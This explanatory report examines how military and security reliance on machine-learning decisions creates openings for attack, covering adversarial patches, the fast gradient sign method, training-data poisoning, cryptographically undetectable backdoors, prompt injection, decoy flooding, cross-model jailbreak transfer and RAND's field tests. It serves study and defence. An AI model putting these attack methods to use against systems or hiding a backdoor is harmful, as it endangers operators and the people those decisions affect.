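# How reliance on automated AI decisions opens security and military systems to manipulation and attack

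## Automated decisions in security and military work, and where an attacker can reach them

Armed forces, intelligence agencies, police forces and companies use software to sort more images, signals, files and documents than their staff could examine by hand. Much of this software relies on machine learning, which means it applies statistical patterns extracted from many examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The resulting program, called a model, can pick out a vehicle in a satellite picture, flag a file as malicious, match a face to a passport photograph or summarise an intelligence report. Its output is then used to make decisions, in some cases about what to bomb.

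A model's output depends on its input and its training data. Anyone who can alter either may be able to change the decision without breaking into a computer. Security researchers have studied this weakness for about two decades and have demonstrated it many times in experiments. It is much harder to establish how often enemies and criminals have exploited it.

Militaries used decision-support systems, software that processes data and recommends a conclusion or action to a person who formally decides, long before machine learning. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, traces them back to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always yield the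 same answer, and anyone can read the formula. Somebody who tampers with the fuel gauge can make the program give a wrong range, but an engineer can work out in advance which false readings would matter. A modern machine-learning model relies on millions of numbers that nobody can read the way they would read that formula, and it may fail on an input that looks ordinary to a person.

An automated decision is one a machine makes itself, or one a person formally approves without checking it independently. An officer who approves the top item on a machine-generated list because the list has been right all week has made an automated decision, even if the records attribute it to the officer.

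### One decision from end to end

In an illustrative case from *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, intelligence analysts ask a system for targets in their area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by local civilians about unusual military traffic. It returns a ranked list with each target's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system matches available aircraft or launchers with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only forces already on station. Their munition has a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against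 the chance that the target escapes.

An outsider could interfere with this process at six points, most of them well before the commander sees anything.

The scene being observed is the easiest part for an attacker to reach. An enemy controls how its own vehicles look from above, and can hide a launcher, build a decoy or paint a pattern on a roof without access to any network. The civilians' posts are also easy to reach, since anybody can write one.

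An attacker can also target the signal that carries information from the scene to the model. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for real ones, such as a false satellite position or ship track. A single system may have many channels open to spoofing. Wood and colleagues list satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' position broadcasts and social media among the feeds of MetaConstellation, a product of the American data company Palantir. The usual defence is sensor fusion, which combines several kinds of sensor so that fooling one is not enough. This defence fails if the attacker can put the same falsehood into several feeds at once.

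An attacker would have to interfere with the training data earlier, sometimes by months. Moise (2026), in *Ucraina transformă inteligența artificială într-un instrument militar*, reported that a platform in Ukraine called Avengers Labs gives defence firms access to millions of annotated video frames from the war. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, described a plan by the firm Enabled Intelligence to train drone models on 500,000 hours of such footage. The way one army behaves on camera thus becomes training data for the other. The exposure may continue after the model enters service. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assume in their general diagram that developers keep retraining a model on data from its own operation.

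A model may also look things up while it works. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for US Army recruiters that draws on a curated collection of approved Army guidance. An outsider would first have to get a document into that collection. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support system, takes in far more text, about 6 million pages a day according to officials cited by Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. No staff could read that much, so if even a small part of it comes from captured papers or the open internet, a sentence planted by an adversary could reach a model before any person had seen it.

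The model has its own supply chain, which consists of the companies that build it and the components they use. Maven runs commercial language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce and analyse language). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said that the department had replaced Anthropic's models in Maven months before, after a contract dispute, and that Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The official wanted several suppliers so as not to depend on one. With several suppliers, a hidden fault in one model no longer affects everything, but the department has more companies to vet.

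The last point is the person who approves. The commander in the example sees a ranked list with confidence levels, after the software has already discarded most of the raw evidence behind it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems shape the range of choices before a human is involved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes this worse. Together, the six points form the system's attack surface, which is all the places where an outsider can influence it.

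### What was in use in 2026

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label drone imagery. Palantir says it now draws on more than 150 sources (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. By early 2026, every US combatant command (the headquarters that run American operations by region or function) held licences (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A Pentagon official said in a talk that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened access to units at every level on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account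 access*).

Palantir says in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) that the Maven software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets. The published figures can neither confirm nor refute this. Terrill cites officials who said they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, and Harper gives 13,000 targets in 38 days. The first figure averages about one target every three minutes, but many teams work in parallel, so this doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. "Used" could also cover anything from first detection to the final paperwork. The staffing figures are more informative. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that 20 people at one Army corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, which leaves far fewer people to notice when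 something looks wrong.

Chatbots reach many more staff but formally make no decisions. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, had served 1.7 million people by September, about 500,000 of them almost daily, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports another official's claim, made one day later, of up to 2 million users a week, so the count is imprecise. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as the intended uses of the military version of ChatGPT, on unclassified material. The Pentagon plans to extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks. Staff have also built 100,000 "agents", programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, though one official complained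 to Vincent that they could not build agents or connect the portal to an inbox. An inbox connection matters because an attacker can more easily reach a model that reads incoming mail by itself than one that sees only what an employee pastes in.

Drone pilots can leave the short final stage of an attack to software. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a Ukrainian model that dozens of units already fly. The pilot steers, selects a target and waits for a red flash that confirms the lock. Then the pilot lets go of the stick, and the onboard computer flies up to the last 500 metres alone. An analyst in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that such software compares camera images with stored examples and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation. Moise reported that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more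 than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use in August. These systems are attractive because they keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, but without that link the pilot cannot correct a mistaken lock.

Civilian systems often decide more on their own than Maven does. A malware detector scores each new file and may block or quarantine it in a fraction of a second, with no person involved. Face verification compares a live picture with a stored one and opens a gate or an account when the similarity passes a set threshold; staff may see only the people it rejects. Searching a large collection for an unknown face is a different task. Clearview AI, which says it holds 10 billion images, has offered that service to Ukraine, and Wood and colleagues call the service's reliability unclear. Attackers can also practise on civilian products. Anyone can buy an antivirus program and test altered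 files against it until one passes, whereas few people outside the US military will ever see how Maven responds to an input.

Full automation in weapons is not new either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that in the 1980s the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on.

### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial input is an image, signal, file or object altered so that a model misjudges it. For example, a criminal can add harmless code to a malicious program until a scanner passes it. An adversarial patch is a pattern printed or painted on something in a scene, such as the roof of a tank, to make a vision model fail. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify both as "evasion", one of eleven attack types in their guide. Several of the eleven, such as copying a model or extracting its training data, are meant to steal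 information and do not influence the model's decisions.

Data poisoning means planting false or altered examples in a model's training data. A spy in a labelling firm, for example, might label a few thousand pictures of missile launchers as lorries. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a face-verification gate could work correctly except that it admits any stranger who wears one particular pair of glasses. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by tampering with the finished model. Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. A line in a captured memo might direct any software that summarises the memo to leave out the river crossing.

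Attackers differ in what they know about the model they are attacking. An army that recovers a crashed drone and copies the model from its computer can prepare a white-box attack, which is made with full knowledge of the model. If it can only watch which decoys the drones dive at, it is limited to a black-box attack, made without access to the model's internals.

The resulting mistakes are either false negatives, where the system misses something that is there, or false positives, where it reports something that is not. A virus scanner that lets a virus through has produced a false negative, while air defence software that classes a flock of birds as a missile has produced a false positive. Operators can usually reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other, because both depend on the alarm threshold. An attacker may want a false negative to keep a tank hidden, or a false positive to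 draw an expensive missile towards a decoy.

### Manipulation, intrusion and error

Suppose a column of tanks fails to appear on a target list. The enemy may have manipulated the vision model's judgement by covering the tanks with patterned netting. In that case, every computer worked as designed and the enemy touched none of them. Or the enemy may have stolen a password and deleted the entry, which is ordinary computer intrusion and would have worked just as well on a list compiled without AI. The model may also have missed the tanks because of snow, which is an error that involves no attacker. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

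Public discussion often conflates attacks that fool a model with other security failures. The same Brennan Center explainer recounts a 2025 Army warning that nobody could tell whether unauthorised users had access to a new battlefield communications system. The flaw was serious and has apparently since been mitigated, but it concerned access to the system, not fooling a model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make a more careful distinction, listing poisoning, false inputs and hidden triggers as adversarial compromise and treating separately the cases in which a model pursues the wrong objective because of how its makers trained it.

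Some cases cross the boundary. An intruder who uses stolen access to alter training data is both breaking into a system and manipulating a model. A good wooden decoy may fool a human analyst as easily as a model, so its success is little evidence of a weakness specific to machines. Frequent ordinary errors also make attacks harder to detect, because the records look much the same whether a model missed a tank because of patterned netting or because of snow.

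### Five grades of evidence

Claims about attacks on AI rest on very different kinds of support, which can be sorted under five labels, from strongest to weakest. The netting can illustrate all five.

| Grade | What it requires | The netting as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented effect | Records show that a real attack changed a real system's decision | Flight logs show that drones passed over netted tanks because the model missed them |
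| Documented attempt | Records show that someone tried, but not that it worked | Troops capture netting with a pattern designed to defeat vision models |
| Field demonstration | Researchers or soldiers make the attack work outdoors or on real equipment | A test team flies a drone over a netted truck, and the model misses it |
| Laboratory result | The attack works on a computer or under controlled conditions | A model misclassifies edited pictures of netted tanks |
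| Argument or scenario | Someone reasons that the attack could work | An analyst writes that patterned netting might defeat drones |

The order reflects how strongly each item supports the claim that attacks happen and work in practice, not how carefully the evidence was gathered. A well-run experiment ranked lower may still deserve more trust than an army's self-interested claim about its enemy's drones.

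Successful laboratory attacks show what is possible under controlled conditions, not what has happened in the field. Experimenters often choose the model, know its internals, keep distance and lighting constant, and try again as often as they like. A tank crew trying to fool an automated system has one attempt, in whatever weather there is, against a model it has probably never seen and perhaps a second sensor as well.

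A lack of confirmed incidents is also hard to interpret. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that outsiders without privileged access can seldom tell what part an AI system played in a particular use of force, and Wood and colleagues acknowledge making educated guesses about the more secret systems. An army whose model has been fooled has good reason to keep quiet, and so does the army that fooled it, because publicity would prompt a repair. Some victims may never find out. A short list of confirmed cases therefore gives a minimum number of attacks, not an estimate of the total.

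## The theoretical case that delegation creates new ways to attack

Confirmed attacks on military AI are few, so much of the concern rests on reasoning about what an attacker could do. Writers on the subject usually offer only a part of that reasoning at a time. Put together, it has six premises:

1. A rule learned from examples can fail on inputs unlike those examples.
2. An attacker can search for such inputs instead of waiting for them to turn up.
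3. Every copy of a model has the same flaws.
4. Automation speeds up decisions and leaves people less time to check them.
5. When an opaque model fails, its owner cannot easily tell accident from sabotage.
6. A system that pools secret and open data gives outsiders more ways in.

If all six claims hold, handing decisions to such a system gives an enemy ways to attack that did not exist when people sorted the same material. The claims are not equally well supported. Mathematics supports the claim that attackers can search for failures, but the claim about speed is mostly about how headquarters organise their work.

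### Learned rules and unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a model until it gives the right answers on a set of examples, but it doesn't determine what the model does with inputs very different from those examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network reported a digit in 98 percent of them, with an average confidence of 93 percent.

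This is not true of all machine learning models. The same researchers tried a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to points it has stored, and it detected no digits in the noise. But such networks cope badly with ordinary variation in what they are supposed to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that by choosing models that are easy to train, the field had ended up with models that are easily misled.

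A person would notice at once that a picture of noise contains no digit. Adversarial inputs are harder to spot because they look ordinary to a person but, to the model, are unlike anything in its training data.

### How an attacker finds a failure

The simplest case is a linear model. It multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

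Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of an image's pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive score means "tank". An attacker wants to lower the score but may change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε. The best plan is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. In symbols, the attacker replaces x with x′ = x − ε·sign(w), where sign(w) is +1 or −1 for each weight. A weight multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value, so the new score is

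w·x′ = w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit lowers the score further, because every pixel already contributes as much as it can.

A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the model 10,000 inputs. If ε = 0.01, each pixel changes by one percent of the brightness scale, which is hard to see. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the system no longer detects the tank.

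Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. The picture that scored 0.6 would nearly always stay between 0.57 and 0.63. The aligned change is 100 times as strong as the random one. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be 1,000 for an image of a million pixels. A model can therefore pass every test with noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights.

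Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, since designers build them from parts that are easy to train. The attacker then needs a substitute for the weights. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost, a measure of how wrong a model with internal numbers θ is about an input x whose correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the cost rises as each input number increases. The fast gradient sign method adds to the input the change

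η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. A computer gets the gradient from a single backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that trains it. The formula gives exactly the attack derived above for a linear classifier, but is only an approximation for a deep network. Even so, in the laboratory it made one digit-recognising network fail on 89 percent of altered test images.

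Researchers still disagree about whether linearity is the real cause of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported evidence against it, finding that networks are markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points instead to networks representing more features than they have neurons, so that changing one feature disturbs others.

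*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a network. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is made up of 3,072 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of cats vary in only about 10 to 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every point, so a small change can make the network label nearly any picture "cat". Across 18 networks, those that better resisted attack had regions of lower dimension, which fits the explanation but does not prove that the geometry is the cause. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls the origin of adversarial inputs an open question.

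The gradient method works whichever explanation is right, so the argument about attacks doesn't depend on settling the dispute. The dispute matters more for whether the weakness can be fixed. Salvatore and colleagues note that after more than a decade of work on defences, networks remain far less robust than human vision.

The derivation assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the model and controls every pixel after the camera has taken the picture. Someone working with paint and netting usually has neither that access nor that control. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, accepts that such attacks take careful preparation and would be rare in everyday life. He thinks this should not reassure armed forces, because their opponents have the time and skill to prepare, and because armies like to send machines into places the enemy controls. This is a good argument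 that enemies will try such attacks, but experiments with real cameras are needed to show whether they would succeed.

### Shared flaws

Two copies of the same model give the same output for the same input, so an image file that fools one copy will fool every other. Drones in the field never receive identical pictures, but the linear account suggests why an attack might still work across them. On this account, the attack depends on the direction of the change rather than the particular picture, so one pattern can work on many pictures. Human sentries vary more, so a disguise that gets past one may fail with another.

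Separately trained models can also share flaws. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, each trained from a different random start, and attacked the group with images designed to fool only one member. The group misclassified 88 percent of them, compared with 91 percent of images designed to fool all twelve.

Those twelve networks had the same design and training data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested language models made by different companies. They estimated how many different strings of text an attacker would need to make every model in a group comply with a harmful request. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.41. After they trained all eight on the outputs of one "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, the average fell to 4.07. Further training on the outputs of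 a second teacher, Claude Opus 4.6, lowered it to 3.82. These estimates are upper bounds, since a better search might have found a smaller set of strings that worked.

Diversity therefore helps, but less when suppliers learn from the same source, which limits how much reassurance the Pentagon can take from having several suppliers of language models. Different defences can also share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a simple attack transferred to filters that clean images before a model sees them, succeeding 80 percent of the time on average. Neither experiment involved target recognition, so the vision models in different drones could share more or fewer weaknesses.

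### Speed, and how to use up a reviewer's time

Admiral Brad Cooper, whom Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, wrote in March 2026 that AI tools can do in seconds work that takes hours or even days, and that humans will always make the final decisions about shooting. Both statements can be true, but they don't specify how people will use the time saved. A staff that receives its target list in a minute instead of six hours could spend the rest of the morning checking it. It loses time for checks only if commanders use the time saved to strike more targets, or if a fast-moving enemy forces them to act sooner.

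DKI APCSS's *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (2026) also points out that even staff with time to spare see only what the software presents. An attacker can exploit this by trying to exhaust the reviewers. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, warns that an enemy could flood decision-support systems with noisy data. A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do without causing the model to misidentify any real target.

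Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. A model detects 90 percent of the real targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other objects, so it produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. The staff have time to check 100 alerts, and they always recognise a real target when they look at one. The enemy then puts out decoys that trigger another 200 false alerts.

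| | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | about 100 | about 300 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 3% |
| Alerts the staff can check | 100 | 100 |
| Real targets the staff find | about 8 | about 3 |

The last row is proportional to the share of alerts checked, because 100 of 109 alerts is 92 percent and 100 of 309 is 32 percent. The model still detects 9 of the 10 targets, as before. The staff would have to check about 280 alerts to again find 8 of them.

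The result depends on the order in which the staff check alerts, which the calculation assumes is random. If the model ranks real targets above decoys, the flood does little harm. If it ranks the decoys higher because they look more like tanks than the real ones do, they fill the top of the list and the staff may find no real targets. The price of decoys also matters, since 200 inflatable launchers are expensive while 200 false social media posts cost almost nothing.

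Even so, the flooded system is much better than no system. Without it, staff who inspected 100 of the 10,000 objects at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding a real target. The danger is that a commander may still believe the list covers most of the real targets.

### Accident, sabotage and undetectable backdoors

Ordinary errors can mask an attack, as with the tanks in the snow, and Kunertova warns that such accidents are a normal result of growing complexity. Unlike somebody looking into a human mistake, an investigator can run the same model on the same input again, if the system stored it, and see whether it fails in the same way. But a rerun cannot show whether somebody built the failure in.

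Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings nobody can tell by inspection whether a model has been sabotaged. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants on any application by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the sabotaged model from an honestly trained one.

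Their first theorem covers any classifier, but it guarantees that the sabotage is hidden only from inspectors who submit inputs and look at the outputs. It assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. These one-way functions can be used to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the model's answer when the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the sabotaged model differs from the original. Seeing other people's altered inputs does not help anyone make a new one. The construction does not try to hide the checker, so an inspector who examines the model's internals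 might notice it.

The second theorem holds even against inspectors who have all the model's internal numbers and its training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, as do codes meant to withstand quantum computers. The theorem covers one training method, random Fourier features, which produces a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer follows the method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that form that layer. No efficient test can tell those numbers from truly random ones, but they contain a secret direction, and shifting an input slightly in that direction reverses the model's answer. The secret is easier to lose here, because anyone who sees one altered input can learn to alter others.

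These proofs show that such backdoors are possible, but not that any model in service has one. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept because developers normally keep adjusting a network's random starting values during training, and it is unclear whether the hidden direction would survive that. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to deeper networks, but only when the honest procedure also cryptographically scrambles the finished model.

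The theorems also concern a dishonest trainer, not an outsider who slips bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an outsider cannot get the same protection if the secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. But the defender must first obtain examples that trigger the backdoor, and an attacker who uses the trigger only once, on the first day of a war, will leave few of them.

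The proofs do not rule out defence either. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that an owner may be able to remove a backdoor without ever finding it. Its example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The answer should still be x + y, but whoever tampered with the program could not predict which sums it would be given. Repeating this and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The method works for a model only if the true relationship it has learned is simple enough, for example close to linear, which excludes tasks like recognising a tank in a photograph. At the other extreme, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that defence, under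 its definition, becomes impossible once models are rich enough to hide a scrambled program.

Military buyers who distrust a supplier cannot rule out sabotage just because an inspection of its model finds nothing. After a disaster, a model's owner may also be unable to prove that nobody sabotaged it. Scenario studies can explore how governments might react to that uncertainty in a crisis.

### Pooled data

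A decision-support system becomes more useful and more exposed as it takes in more data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*. Developers therefore have good reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, which outsiders can reach more easily.

A near miss in 2026 shows how mixing public and secret material can go wrong. According to a CNN investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air before officials checked the report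 and called off the boarding. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also carries this account. Nobody has suggested that an enemy caused the mistake, but a false public claim planted on purpose could end up formatted as a secret report in the same way.

More sources can also make a system safer, which is the point of sensor fusion. Suppose a system has ten independent feeds and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of them. If a single feed is enough to trigger a conclusion, the attacker succeeds 65 percent of the time. If three feeds have to agree, the chance falls to 7 percent, assuming the attacker cannot plant the same false information in several feeds at once. Whether pooling sources helps the attacker or the defender depends on how the system weighs them.

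### The objection that nothing here is new in kind

Armies built dummy tanks, broadcast false radio traffic and ran double agents before machine learning existed. Each premise of the theoretical case also has a human counterpart. People misjudge situations their training did not cover. Camouflage designers look for whatever fools the eye. Soldiers who learn from the same manual share its errors, and commanders have always had to decide quickly. After a failed operation, staffs have often wondered whether the cause was bad luck or a traitor. Headquarters have always mixed reliable reports with rumours.

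Kunertova compares AI with existing cyber risks and finds no vulnerabilities that are new in kind. She argues that people, who fall for fraudulent emails and lose skills as they delegate work, remain a weaker point than the data, algorithms or hardware. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, argues instead that AI systems can be attacked in ways traditional platforms cannot, and that such attacks need few resources. Neither provides measurements that would settle the question. Kunertova drew on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, and Saltini writes that adversaries are probably already working on such attacks but gives no example of one against a military model.

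The objection is strongest when delegation is compared with leaving the work to people. In the flooding example, staff using the swamped software still found about 30 times as many targets as they would have found without it. Developers can also test a model on a million pictures before deployment and repair every copy overnight, neither of which is possible with human sentries.

Danks answers that no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle, as researchers have made an image classifier do. The difference is real, but it partly favours the defender, because anyone who looks at the picture can easily spot such an absurd mistake. Danks grants this but worries about systems where nobody looks. Some sensors pick out anomalies on board and may not keep the original image, which would leave nothing for a person to check.

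Automation may change what an attacker gets for the effort, although the same kinds of methods seem to have long been used. An attacker has to pay for every dummy tank, whereas a pattern that defeats a model takes one expensive search, after which each copy needs only paint. This favours the attacker only if the pattern works outdoors against a model the attacker has never seen, which mathematics cannot show.

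How many systems one attack can fool depends on how similar their models are and how differently each copy sees the scene. A flaw shared by 1,000 drones is more useful to an enemy than one tired sentry, but not if the trick needs a particular angle and good light. Speed increases the number of decisions a deception can affect before anyone notices it. If staff make 20 decisions an hour and a deception goes unnoticed for six hours, it can affect 120 decisions; software that makes 500 an hour would have made 3,000. The important factor is how long the deception goes unnoticed, which depends on how closely people watch.

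The argument that delegation creates new ways to attack is strongest on detectability. For a narrow class of models, Goldwasser and colleagues have proved something close to a guarantee that inspecting the model itself will reveal nothing. No such guarantee protects a human traitor, who has a past, contacts and perhaps a bank account to investigate. It is not yet known whether investigators can tell an attack from an error in the systems now in service, and finding out will require records of real incidents. The claim about speed has to be tested by observing targeting teams at work, to see whether they spend the hours they save on checking or on more targets.

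## Experiments with manipulated sensor inputs, on computers and in the field

The gradient sign attack edits a picture's pixels, but an enemy with paint or netting can change only the scene. The disguise must work in sunlight, from a distance, at odd angles and through a camera with limited resolution. In tests, attacks that nearly always succeed on a computer often fail, or work far less well, in front of a real camera.

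In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on cameras, radar and voice recognition using one imagined mission, in which a US force searches for a valuable enemy object. The force's staff can look at only a small part of the incoming data, so software sorts it first, and people check what the software reports but not what it misses.

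The RAND team assumed that the enemy had no access to American computers, since an intruder there could do worse things than alter pixels. It studied only attacks that hide something and left out decoys, citing limited time and money and its sponsor's wishes. RAND's conclusion that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies therefore covers only false negatives, not attacks that flood a system with false positives.

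### How much the attacker has to know

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and ships. RAND trained a small network that labelled 73 percent of clean test pictures correctly. The researchers then attacked it five times with the gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew. An attacker who lacked the model trained a substitute, used it to work out the changes to the pictures, and tried the changed pictures on the original.

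| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten kinds of object would score 10 percent, so even the black-box attacker, who knew nothing about the model, made it almost useless. Keeping the model secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. When the researchers blurred the black-box attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different camera, accuracy rose by only two more points.

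These are laboratory results on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and the attacker could alter every pixel. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the black-box attack worked so well because the pictures in the collection are very similar, which made it easy to train a good substitute. An army that doesn't know which model an enemy drone uses would probably have to train its substitute on pictures that vary much more.

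The team tried two defences on the same network. One split the training data three ways to train three models, so that two spares would be ready if an enemy stole the first. Each model was trained on only a third of the data, and its accuracy under a black-box attack was 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on everything. The other defence scrambled the pixels in a secret way before they reached the model. This made the attacks much less effective but lowered the model's normal accuracy by 20 percent.

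### A Jeep in the desert

For the second experiment, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in California's Mojave Desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone. The team fixed printed adversarial patches, up to four feet (1.2 metres) square, to its roof or laid them along the route. The drone recorded 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet. The team targeted several versions of a widely used object detector, each trained on different pictures, and had full knowledge of all of them when designing the patches.

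*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on this trial, uses mean average precision as its main score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports things that aren't there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. In tests on a computer, the larger patch cut the score of a model trained on aerial pictures of cars from 0.45 to 0.00, and that of a model trained to find Humvees from 0.71 to 0.02.

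The Humvee result is less impressive than it looks, because that model's average recall, which reflects how many of the real objects it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. It still found nearly all the Humvees it had found before, but false alarms now far outnumbered them. A third model, trained on satellite pictures, scored just 0.05 before the attack. The RAND report describes all three models as reduced to nearly zero, which is true of their precision, but only some of them had stopped detecting real objects.

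Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame from the outdoor tests in which a printed patch worked as intended. The RAND report does show a partial effect in frames from about 100 feet, where the software drew two boxes around parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole. An analyst would still have known from the two boxes that something was there. Above roughly that height, the patches had no effect because the camera could no longer make out the pattern.

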